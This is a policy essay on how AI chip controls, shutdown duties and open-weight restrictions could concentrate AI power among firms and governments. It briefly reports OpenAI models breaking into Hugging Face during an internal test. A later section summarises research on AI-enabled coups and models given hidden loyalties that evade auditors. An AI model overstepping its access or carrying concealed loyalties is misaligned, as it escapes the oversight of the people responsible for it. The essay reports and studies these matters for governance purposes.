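The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, would rather give people a reason to choose American open models. It argues that Chinese models succeed mainly on price, because many companies can host the same weights and competition between them pushes the price towards the cost of computing. American developers publish weights irregularly, so businesses cannot plan around the next release. They also keep their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation.

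Those developers have, however, asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would protect them from competition law when they cooperate against security threats such as the theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute proposes requiring any company that uses the safe harbour to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

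This avoids most of the constitutional problem, because a company that dislikes the conditions can decline the safe harbour. It also partly meets the House committees' first recommendation, to build an American alternative. Zhou reports that Nvidia has already put about $800 million into one possible alternative, Reflection AI, a start-up that released its first open-weight model in October.

The proposal does little about misuse, because it would add to the supply of capable open models and leave the Chinese ones available. Its success would also depend on the age of the published models. The best Chinese models currently trail the best American ones by three months, so a year-old American model would be about nine months behind the Chinese ones and would win few customers. To compete on ability, American companies would have to publish models only about three months old, when defenders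 might still be fixing the flaws those models can exploit. The independent evaluators would face strong commercial pressure to approve each model on time.

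## How the restrictions could concentrate AI among large firms

All three restrictions could leave powerful AI in the hands of fewer companies, even if every regulator is honest and every safety concern is real. Complying with a rule can cost a small developer almost as much as a large one, so some small developers will close or sell themselves to a rival. Customers who can no longer download a model will have to rent one. The remaining companies can raise prices and decide what everyone's models refuse to do. They can also use their best models to build better ones, which makes it harder each year for a newcomer to catch up. Once hospitals, banks and government departments depend on those companies, officials will find it difficult to punish them or relax the rules that protect them.

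This could happen in five ways, most of which apply to some restrictions more than others.

| Channel | Chip controls | Shutdown duties | Limits on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compliance costs | Customer checks and tracking, mostly for chip sellers and cloud companies | Emergency systems and staff, for companies above the size limit | Safety tests before release |
| Slow or unpredictable approval | Export licences | None before release, though an order could stop a start-up's supplier | Release licences and waiting periods |
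| Scarcer chips | Yes, for buyers who need a licence | No | No |
| Fewer free models | Indirectly, if foreign developers train fewer | Only if the duty covers published copies | Yes |
| Large firms shaping the rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Howard's case against licensing

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made most of this argument in July 2023 in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, a response to a white paper that proposed safety standards and licences for the most advanced models. Many of the people who wrote the white paper had connections to OpenAI or Google.

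Howard points out that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never cause harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on safe models will therefore keep the public from using them directly and allow only a narrow service such as ChatGPT. But the people who hold the full model can retrain it, study its weights and use it to develop the next one, so their lead grows. Licensing adds to their advantage because a newcomer needs permission before building anything as good as what the leaders already have. Howard warns that the licensing board would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world", and that people who want power would try to take it over.

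He also expected the rules to fail, because other groups would steal the weights or spend the roughly $100 million it then cost to train a rival model. He preferred to regulate dangerous uses and require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure.

Howard's forecast that most people would reach the best models only through restricted services describes 2026 fairly well, but no licensing law caused this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept their best weights private and charged for access, so some causes of concentration among the leading developers would remain even if governments repealed every rule. Howard also claims that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity". This is hard to reconcile with what happened in July 2026, when several OpenAI models, including an unreleased one, broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Rules that covered only customers'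 use of a model would not have applied to that test.

### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 revived the argument, because US officials were considering measures against Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it. The signatories argue that open weights create competition among chipmakers, cloud companies and application developers as well as among model developers. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because nobody can recall weights once they are released, but they oppose banning them. They also ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power.

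David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on technology, accused Anthropic of not wanting competition. According to ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), he argued that American companies would suffer if officials declared Chinese open models "tainted" by theft. He named the start-ups Thinking Machines and Cursor, both of which had built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

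In August 2025 Sacks saw "5 major American companies vigorously competing" (Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025), but by September 2026 he described a duopoly in which Anthropic and OpenAI led in market share, revenue growth and ability (Wallstreetcn's *AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价*). Revenue may well have become that concentrated in a year, but ability is more widely spread. In an analysis of Moonshot AI's K3, the researcher Nathan Lambert ranked Anthropic and OpenAI first, followed by six other developers, three of them Chinese.

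Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, argued that the government could discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. In a 17 July post reproduced in onusoz (2026), he predicted that agencies would issue warnings, for example that Chinese models might contain backdoors. Such a warning "needn't be that well justified", he wrote, because banks and other regulated companies would avoid the models anyway. Ball presented this as the administration's best strategy, but cautioned against frightening large cloud companies so much that start-ups had to use less reliable hosts. Truth on the Market calls the approach protectionism without the usual burden of proof. A large bank could pay for its own security review of a Chinese model, but a small one would probably buy from a company such as OpenAI instead.

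Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only leading American lab that declined to sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He wrote that a ban on their use by American businesses would protect AI companies from competition but would not stop criminals or foreign armies. He supports chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

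Those measures could still restrict Anthropic's competitors. Chip controls and action against distillation would slow Chinese developers. An open model might also fail a safety test that a closed one passed, because users can remove the open model's safeguards. Amodei accepts that this could happen and argues that tests should decide whether open models are riskier. He also favours exempting weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

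#### Interests on every side

*Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (Axios, 2026) points out that a company's business model is a fairly good guide to its position. Anthropic earns its money by selling access to closed models. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run models, whoever made them. The newsletter A Letter a Day describes Nvidia's $26 billion investment in open-weight research as "layer defense", in which a company that dominates one part of an industry pays to make a neighbouring part cheap. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out the computers on which customers run open models, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, another signatory, owns stakes in start-ups that use them.

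OpenAI and Google signed the letter although they mostly sell closed models. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, asked whether such support was genuine. Signing required little of the companies, because the letter does not commit them to publishing anything.

### Who writes the rules

Sacks calls Anthropic's proposals an attempt at regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* explains that this can happen without corruption when lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the companies they want to regulate, and those companies end up writing the rules.

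Large AI companies have proposed rules. Anthropic suggested in June that the government should be able to block models that fail independent safety tests. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed what Import AI (2026) called a "FINRA for AI". FINRA is a private body, funded by brokers, that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision.

The evidence that the companies want to ban open models is weaker. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) repeats an anonymous source's claim that leading labs "or their allies" lobby for a ban every three to five months. Amodei's denial covers only Anthropic, and the source named no lab, so both statements could be true.

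Some of the proposals do not look like attempts to exclude small rivals. Anthropic suggested penalties based on a company's global revenue, so it would risk paying far more than a start-up, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). The leading labs also disagree about how strict the rules should be. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a bill requiring independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with lawsuits and fines for companies that failed to comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026)).

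Companies can also capture a regulator to weaken the rules. Nvidia persuaded Congress to drop the GAIN AI Act's chip restrictions in 2025, and the AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes an aggressive campaign to portray AI regulation as needless bureaucracy. Such lobbying is a good reason to have independent experts write and test the rules, but it is not evidence that fewer rules would reduce large companies' influence.

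### Compliance costs and the revenue line

Suppose a law costs any developer $5 million a year for testing, security and legal work. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. The larger company can recover the money with a price rise that customers hardly notice, while the smaller one will probably have to raise more from investors or stop developing models.

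A revenue exemption removes the burden from small companies but imposes all of it at once on a company that crosses the threshold. If the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, one with $499 million pays nothing and one with $501 million pays $5 million, or 1% of its revenue. If the second company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit, it needs another $25 million in revenue to cover that. A company near the threshold therefore has a reason to stay below $500 million unless it expects to grow past $525 million.

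With the same costs and a $10 million threshold, the company would have to grow to $35 million for crossing it to be worthwhile. A high threshold therefore distorts growth less, but it covers fewer developers. Both SB 53 and the AI Kill Switch Act set the threshold at $500 million, though SB 53 exempts smaller developers from only some of its duties.

Few companies with $10 million in revenue would face these laws. A training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million, assuming H100s cost $2 an hour and run at 40% of their peak speed. Spending $5 million on compliance would add less than 4%, which a company able to raise $140 million for one run could probably also raise.

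That will change if lawmakers leave the threshold alone and chips continue to deliver twice as much computing per dollar every two years. In six years, the same run would cost about $17 million, and $5 million would add almost 30% to that. High compliance costs are therefore a weak objection to the American laws of 2025 and 2026, but a much stronger one to a fixed threshold.

The $5 million figure is an illustration, and the real cost depends on what a rule requires. A company can publish a safety framework with a few staff, but twice-yearly independent tests require outside specialists. OpenAI tested gpt-oss by retraining it as a well-funded attacker would, and testing an open model that thoroughly could cost even more. A start-up that had to repeat such a test before each release might keep its weights private, which requires less testing, or not build the model at all.

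### Waiting for approval

Delay harms a company more if it has only one product. A start-up with $30 million in the bank that spends $5 million a month can last six months without revenue, and a 90-day review before its first release would use up half that time. A large company can keep selling its existing models while it waits.

Sacks's main objection to having federal agencies approve models before release is that foreign developers will not wait for approval. He wrote that the US was "tying itself in knots" over such proposals. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* noted that Moonshot did not submit K3 to the voluntary White House review. If approval became compulsory only for American developers, customers could turn to Chinese models as well as to the largest American companies. The rule would concentrate the US market much more if the government also shut out Chinese models.

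Sacks has also said that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replies that many industries thrive under safety regulation. That answers the claim that approval would ruin the industry, but an industry can thrive with very few companies. Boeing and Airbus, for example, build most of the world's large passenger aircraft, although the high cost of designing an airliner probably explains more of this than safety certification does.

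An approval requirement favours large companies more when officials have not published their criteria. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, could arrange to discuss coming releases with the White House and members of Congress in late July. Few start-ups could do the same. Limited releases can also favour large customers. Officials cleared Claude Mythos 5 for more than 100 institutions before other users could use it again.

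But large companies are not guaranteed favourable treatment. In June the government acted against Anthropic, one of the two revenue leaders, and its competitors had almost 19 days to win over its customers. Informal approval mainly benefits companies that officials trust, and a new administration may trust different ones.

### Access to chips

Export controls affect small companies differently in different countries, and they are unlikely to hurt small American developers much. An American start-up needs no export licence to buy or rent chips at home, and restrictions on sales to China leave more chips for everyone else.

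The shortage of computing capacity in China is severe, and it probably favours large companies with their own data centres. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after launching K3 because it had run out of capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Alibaba, by contrast, develops its Qwen models and owns a large cloud business.

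American rules can favour American cloud companies abroad. The November 2026 rule on remote access exempts many American-owned buyers from the new licence requirement for chips sent to countries such as Malaysia. The June version of the Chip Security Act allows certification only where a US company or its subsidiary keeps control of the chips. A Malaysian data-centre owner could therefore face licences, audits or constant location checks that Amazon could avoid for a data centre in the same country.

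The five largest owners' share of AI computing power rose from 63% to 71% while the export controls were in force. Those companies also spent far more on data centres than almost anyone else could afford, and Epoch AI's estimates cannot separate the effect of that spending from the effect of the controls.

A hard cap on training would concentrate AI more than export controls do. It would stop the largest companies from outspending their rivals on new models. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would let people keep using existing models, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would keep ones trained with far more computing power than the cap allows. No newcomer could legally train an equivalent, and the draft's restrictions on algorithm research would also keep newcomers from finding ways to catch up with less computing power. Existing open models such as K3 would then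 be the main alternative, and a ban on hosting those would leave most customers with only a few suppliers.

### Competition from free models

Open weights can hold down prices because any company with enough chips can offer the same model. Truth on the Market argues that a ban would give a small group of American companies a "legally protected moat". Evidence on prices, spending and business use can help estimate how much competition would disappear.

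At launch, K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, Mowshowitz reported. Anthropic charges $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 5, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up behind open models* (2026). K3 is therefore 40% cheaper per token, but the saving disappears if it needs two-thirds more tokens for the same task. Semafor found that K3 used far more tokens than American models. On one word-puzzle test, K3's score was among the best, but it cost more to run than Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most expensive public model.

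Smaller open models can save customers much more. In the AI Security Institute's cost comparison, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about a seventieth as much as Claude Opus, although it did not get as far. A ban on open weights would therefore matter most to companies with large amounts of routine work that does not need the best model.

Closed models compete on price as well. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* reported that Meta, SpaceX and Moonshot released cheap models within eight days in July. SpaceX's Grok 4.5 cost less than half as much as Claude Opus 4.8. Without open models, OpenAI and Anthropic would still face price pressure, but mainly from other very large companies.

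Spending figures suggest that open models have limited commercial importance. According to the newsletter *The man behind the curtain*, Sacks said on a show in July that their share of business spending on AI had fallen from 19% to 11%. On the same show, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya countered that revenue figures miss "dark tokens", such as those a company generates on its own machines.

Spending also understates how much open models are used, because they are cheaper. If open models cost 60% as much per token as closed ones, 11% of spending buys about 17% of the tokens. If they cost a tenth as much, it buys 55%. But low prices alone could explain why the share of spending fell only if open models became cheaper faster than closed ones. No government had banned open models, so many businesses seem to have preferred to pay for closed ones.

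Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) cites an Andreessen Horowitz estimate that, among start-ups that use open models, about 80% depend on Chinese ones. Chatham House expects a ban to fall hardest on British companies that cannot afford the fees of the largest American labs. Companies that have retrained an open model on their own data would lose the most, because they could not transfer that work to a closed model.

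Lower prices also leave companies less money to develop new models. Ball argues that open models are "decelerationist" because they deter investment in data centres. Lambert agrees that open models reduce the leading labs' profits and make it harder for those labs to raise money. He welcomes this because he thinks slower progress gives society more time to prepare, and spreading power among more companies is safer than relying on one. Truth on the Market doubts that investment would fall much, because customers will keep paying for the best models if they are worth the price. Whether a ban on open weights would speed up AI development therefore depends on how many customers would otherwise switch to free models that are a few months old.

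### Open weights and the ownership of computers

The main reply to the concentration argument is that AI is already concentrated and that publishing weights does little to change this. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made this case in a 2024 *Nature* paper, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. A few large companies control the computing power, much of the data, and the routes to customers. Some also control basic tools, such as PyTorch, a widely used model-building library that began at Meta. When a company publishes a model, outsiders improve it without pay and build products that fit the company's systems. Openness can make a model easier to study and reuse, but in this view it cannot by itself make the industry more equal.

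The list of signatories to the July letter supports this. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, four of the five companies that together owned 71% of AI computing power, signed it. They would be unlikely to have signed if open weights threatened their position. Stratechery's *Who’s Afraid of Chinese Models?* explains that open weights are not free to use, because every answer requires computing power, and most customers rent that power from a cloud company. *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) argues that the industry's two camps are leading toward the same future.

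Chinese developers can use free weights to gain customers in the same way. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) compares their strategy to Huawei's in telecommunications: they give away the model, sell cloud services and other related products, and gain customers who find it hard to leave.

But a company that owns only the computers has less power than one that also owns the only copy of the model. If Amazon raised its price for running K3, a customer could move the same model to another host, or to its own servers, without testing a different one. No host can withdraw K3 from the market or decide for everyone what K3 refuses to do. When Moonshot ran short of chips in July, its customers could only wait for capacity or use another model. After Moonshot published the weights, anyone with spare chips could serve K3.

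Open weights do less to spread the power to develop new models. Lambert emphasises that Moonshot had far less money than OpenAI or Anthropic, but Moonshot was still a large, well-funded company. People who use K3 depend on a company like this to train and publish a successor. Uren cites reports that Beijing is considering export restrictions on new open models. If the leading open-weight developers stopped publishing, the benefit to competition would fade as their existing models became outdated.

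The reply therefore refutes the claim that open weights are enough to prevent concentration, but not the claim that restricting them would make concentration worse. A government that left open weights unrestricted would still have to deal with the ownership of data centres.

### Remedies for small firms and researchers

An exemption is the simplest remedy, and its effect depends on who or what qualifies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose laws that cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. A start-up would then know in advance that it was exempt, but it would stay exempt even if it built a dangerous model. Amodei prefers to exempt less capable models, which avoids this problem but requires someone to measure what each model can do.

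Governments could pay for that first measurement. Institutes in the US and UK tested K3's cyber abilities, so a law could have them run a basic test on any new model. It could then impose further duties only if they found a dangerous ability. To recover the cost, the government could charge developers a share of revenue. A fee of 0.05% would take $5 million from a company with $10 billion in revenue and $5,000 from one with $10 million, with no sudden increase at a revenue threshold. But if the fees funded the testing institute directly, it would depend on the companies that paid the most, which could make regulatory capture more likely. Paying the fees into the general budget and funding the institute separately would reduce that risk.

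Public computing programmes would help small developers that cannot afford enough chips. At $2 an hour, $1 billion would rent about 57,000 H100s for a year. Running at 40% of their peak speed, they could complete seven training runs of 10²⁶ operations. Alternatively, 1,000 research groups could each have about 57 chips, enough to run two copies of K3 all year. The same money would help much less in a race with the largest companies. Ball wrote that, while he was in government, people lobbied him for a federal data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where start-ups could train models and give them away. He objects that this would make AI a state service. A programme that rented chips from Amazon or Microsoft, rather than using data centres built by the government, would also pay the companies whose dominance it was supposed to reduce.

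Many researchers would need access to model weights as well as computing power. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research", because scientists can modify and study them more freely than closed ones. If a government restricted open weights, it could still give them to approved researchers under security conditions, but they could leak, as the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model did. Researchers could instead work on secure computers that prevent them from copying the weights, and an independent body could approve their projects so that a company could not refuse its critics. Neither arrangement would help small businesses.

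Competition law can deal with some causes of concentration that safety rules do not affect. Authorities could stop a large cloud company from buying a promising rival, or from offering its own models better terms than it gives a competitor that rents its computers. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant companies could absorb weakened rivals after a crash in AI investment unless regulators act first. High compliance costs would make such takeovers more likely by giving companies short of money another reason to sell.

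The leading developers have asked for an exemption from parts of competition law so that they can cooperate on security. Sacks opposes this because he considers safety a company's basic responsibility, not something to trade for legal privileges. Lawmakers could limit such an exemption to sharing information about attacks, stolen weights and dangerous flaws, and exclude any agreement on prices, customers or release dates. Even with those limits, a major competition case can take years, while the best open models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only a few months. By the time a court ruled that a company had wrongly kept a rival out of the market, both companies' models would be long out of date.

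## How the restrictions could concentrate power in governments and chip-exporting countries

Whoever can withhold chips, disable them or order a model offline has power over everyone who depends on those chips or models. This would be true even if hundreds of companies competed to build AI. They may not need to use that power, because a company or country that fears losing access may change its behaviour in advance.

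### Governments, exporters and chipmakers

A government can use this power on companies in its own territory. Suppose a minister dislikes how a popular model answers questions about an election. A court might overturn a ban on those answers, but the minister could get the same result by privately hinting that the company's next release may face a longer safety review. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic concerned cybersecurity, but the letter gave no details of the government's concern, so an official with a political motive could have sent a similar one.

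Countries that export AI chips have power over those that import them, but at present that power works slowly. A country that can no longer buy chips keeps the ones it has and mostly falls behind as others buy more. If the world's computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, the country's share falls to 38% of its former level after one year and 15% after two. This gradual decline gives it time to negotiate or look for another supplier. But if every chip needed a new licence each week to keep working, the exporter could stop nearly all of them within a week. A system intended to disable smuggled chips would therefore also give the exporter a much faster sanction against lawful buyers.

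A chipmaker has power over its customers. Nvidia accounts for more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. When chips are scarce, Nvidia can choose which customers to supply first, and it signs the firmware that its chips accept. It has less reason than a government to punish customers, since it would lose sales. But the US government has authority over Nvidia and could order it to use this power.

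### Where the chips are and who controls them

Many governments now want "AI sovereignty", meaning the ability to build, use and regulate AI without another country's permission. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) measures one part of this by how much AI computing power is on a country's territory, who owns the data centres and who supplied the chips.

ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports on a survey of nine American, Chinese and European cloud providers with about 70% of the world market. The providers had 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of connected data centres, and 132 of these had AI chips. The 132 regions were in 33 countries, nine of which had only chips suited to inference. Among the 33, Brazil was the only country in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa. Smaller local providers may add to these totals.

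OECD's *The geography of AI compute* explains that the survey makes computing power look more evenly spread than it is, because it records whether a region has AI chips but not how many. The US had only 26 of the 132 regions, or 20%. Using customs records, Epoch AI's newer *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the US and about 10% is in China, including chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for everyone else. The Taiwanese outlet SunMedia reported that the US share of new capacity rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

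Customs records may understate China's share. Epoch AI separately estimated that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s, about a third of China's computing power, had been smuggled into the country by the end of 2025. The plausible range was 290,000 to 1.6 million.

A foreign government may still have power over a data centre on a country's own soil. The US and China both have laws that can make their companies hand over data stored abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the US. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total value. Among projects for AI, the American share of value was 56%. Projects operated by Chinese companies accounted for 5% of the total value, although public information on China is poor.

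If American companies run about half of the 18% of computing power outside the US and China, the US government has some legal authority over roughly 81% of the world's total. This estimate combines two datasets, and Richardson and colleagues could not identify the operator for 36% of the value in theirs. They also caution that legal authority does not guarantee control, which depends on enforcement and the company's cooperation.

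Even a locally owned data centre usually depends on foreign chips. For example, Nvidia and Deutsche Telekom are building a "sovereign" AI cloud for Germany that can meet the first two of Hawkins and colleagues' tests, but its chips are American and subject to US re-export rules. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares the sale of such projects to governments with earlier struggles over sovereign oil.

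Countries that rent computing power are easier to cut off than those that import chips, because a cloud provider can disconnect a customer in minutes. The US accounts for an estimated 87% of the world's cloud computing exports, according to the World Bank, and low-income countries have less than 0.1% of the capacity in data centres that rent out space. But the bank doesn't conclude that every country should build its own data centres. A small country might spend a large part of its technology budget on one that it could not fully use and that still needed American chips.

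### China's summons of Nvidia

China reacted to the possibility of an off-switch before any law required one. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20 chip. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and said US experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was already mature. Fortune reported that Nvidia denied its chips had backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely.

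Chinese officials then discouraged purchases of the H20, and in September the regulator told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to the Financial Times. In November Reuters reported that Beijing had ordered new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, and Beijing already wanted companies to buy from Huawei, so the summons may have been partly a pretext. But a buyer that finds no backdoor may still worry if it thinks Congress might later require an off-switch that Nvidia could add through a firmware update. Petrie's proposal suggests such an update is possible for the H100.

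Few other countries could respond as China did. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Huawei cannot fully supply China, let alone replace Nvidia in Brazil or Malaysia. American chip restrictions are therefore more likely to leave importing countries short of chips than to push them to Chinese suppliers.

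### Why importers turn to open weights

Importers can switch to Chinese models much more easily than to Chinese chips. A country without a leading developer can download an open-weight model and keep using it on local machines, whatever the US or Chinese government decides.

The June directive made this advantage more obvious by cutting off foreign users of two leading American models overnight. The next day, Z.AI released GLM-5.2, promising access across borders, according to Lawfare. A day after that, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Japan's Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Lawfare says the timing was no coincidence. The developers must have begun work on these models long before the directive, so it could have influenced when they released the models and how they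 marketed them, but not their decision to build them.

Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, predicted that much of the world would "at least on the margin" prefer Chinese open-weight models to leading American ones (Axios, *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, 2026). A US ban on hosting Chinese models could also push foreign users towards Chinese companies. If the ban covered American companies' data centres abroad, a Kenyan business that used Kimi K3 through Amazon would have to find another host, and a Chinese cloud company would be an obvious choice.

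The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that Europeans who adopt Chinese open models uncritically would replace one dependency with another. A Lawfare article on China's strategy gives the example of Ethiopia, which needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power over its telecommunications network. A downloaded model creates a weaker dependency, though its users still need chips and, eventually, a newer model.

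### Beijing's draft controls

In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the controls would cover the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology but not access through a programming interface.

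Later that month, CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* described the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open-weight models. The evidence so far suggests that Beijing is supervising open releases more closely, not ending them. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), citing an account linked to state television, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process that lets them publish models openly and license them abroad.

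China's draft is almost the reverse of the American approach. In June the US treated the use of a hosted model as an export, but its rules don't control published weights. China would control the transfer of models but not hosted services. This is worse for importers in one respect, because they would have a service that a company in Beijing could switch off instead of a copy they could keep.

In July the state-run Global Times quoted analysts who said American restrictions were meant to protect a technological monopoly (Zhang, 2026, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*). Three months later, China's own proposal showed that a government can praise open models as a public good and still want to decide who gets them.

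Some importers are trying to spread the risk. The EU's planned Cloud and AI Development Act sets four levels of sovereignty with different requirements for European ownership and location, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*. Brookings (2026) considers complete independence impractical and recommends "managed interdependence", in which countries identify what they depend on, use several suppliers and adopt standards that make it easier to switch. This works better for cloud services and models than for chips, which have few suppliers.

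### How unrestricted AI could concentrate power

Fewer restrictions would not necessarily spread power more widely. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country. Coup leaders today need soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. AI systems that could do those jobs would remove the protection that such refusals provide.

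The report describes three dangers. The head of a state or company could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone could also give an AI system a secret loyalty, so that it behaves normally in tests but later helps that person take power. Finally, a small group could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or developing weapons.

Lamerton and colleagues tested how easily auditors could find a secret loyalty in an AI model. They trained four versions of Qwen to encourage extreme, harmful actions in favour of a particular politician, but only in narrow circumstances. Auditors who could only question the models struggled to detect the loyalty, but monitoring the training data revealed it. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest models. Still, the results suggest that auditors need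 the training data, which developers of open-weight models often keep private.

Supporters of controls can use this argument in several ways. A government that tracks large clusters of chips would notice if one company were gathering far more than its rivals. Compulsory audits could check a model for secret loyalties before an army or ministry adopted it. An official with a shutdown power could stop a company's leaders from using a model to seize control, although the AI Kill Switch Act would not cover a model they used only internally. Export controls could deny an authoritarian government the chips for mass surveillance.

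Open weights only partly protect against exclusive access, because leading companies have private models better than anything they sell or publish. The public might get a comparable open model months later, after a group had already used the private one. But open models would still help if a few months' lead were too small to overcome a country's other defences.

Controls could also make a coup easier. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar include heads of government among the people who might attempt one. Such a leader could use an off-switch to disable everyone else's AI while keeping the government's own running, gaining exclusive access to AI without having to build a better model. They therefore recommend sharing advanced capabilities among several independent groups and avoiding a single central AI project unless it is needed to reduce other risks. That advice counts against proposals for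 a treaty that would reserve the largest training runs for one international laboratory.

Whether it is more dangerous for governments or companies to control AI depends partly on the country. Voters, judges and journalists may restrain an elected government more than they restrain a company's founder. In a country without independent courts or a free press, the power to shut down AI would mainly strengthen leaders who already face few checks.

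### What safeguards can and cannot prevent

Safeguards that protect an American company from its own government may do nothing for a hospital in Malaysia.

| Safeguard | Whom it restrains | Who could still abuse the power |
|---|---|---|
| Judicial review | Officials who act against companies in their own country | Officials who act against foreign buyers |
| Published criteria | Officials who favour or punish particular companies | Officials who can rewrite vague criteria |
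| Time limits | Officials who want to keep a model offline indefinitely | Officials who issue one order after another |
| Shared keys | Any single key holder | A group with enough keys, or a chipmaker that can bypass them |
| International inspection | Countries that hide chips or conceal the reasons for refusals | Inspectors who spy, and exporters who openly refuse to sell |

Courts could check the use of a shutdown law more easily than they can check export controls. The AI Kill Switch Act would let a company appeal to a federal court, whereas the US export-control law of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of government agencies. A company can still challenge an export control by arguing that officials exceeded their legal authority or violated the Constitution. Foreign buyers have a weaker position, because American judges rarely overrule the president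 on foreign policy and national security. Court review can also be too slow to affect a restriction. The government lifted the June directive before a court had ruled on it.

Published criteria would make unequal treatment easier to prove. If the law listed the dangerous abilities that justified an order, a company could show that a rival's model had the same abilities. A chip-importing country would benefit less, because the exporting country could change the criteria as quickly as the US has changed its policy on chip sales to China.

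A time limit on a shutdown order protects users of a hosted model because the model comes back when the order expires. When a chip licence expires, however, the chip stops working, so officials can shut it down by not renewing the licence. To protect lawful owners, a licensing law would have to require automatic renewal for registered chips unless officials obtained a court order to refuse. Unregistered chips would get no renewal, so officials could still shut down smuggled chips. Lawmakers would also have to limit repeated orders based on the same evidence.

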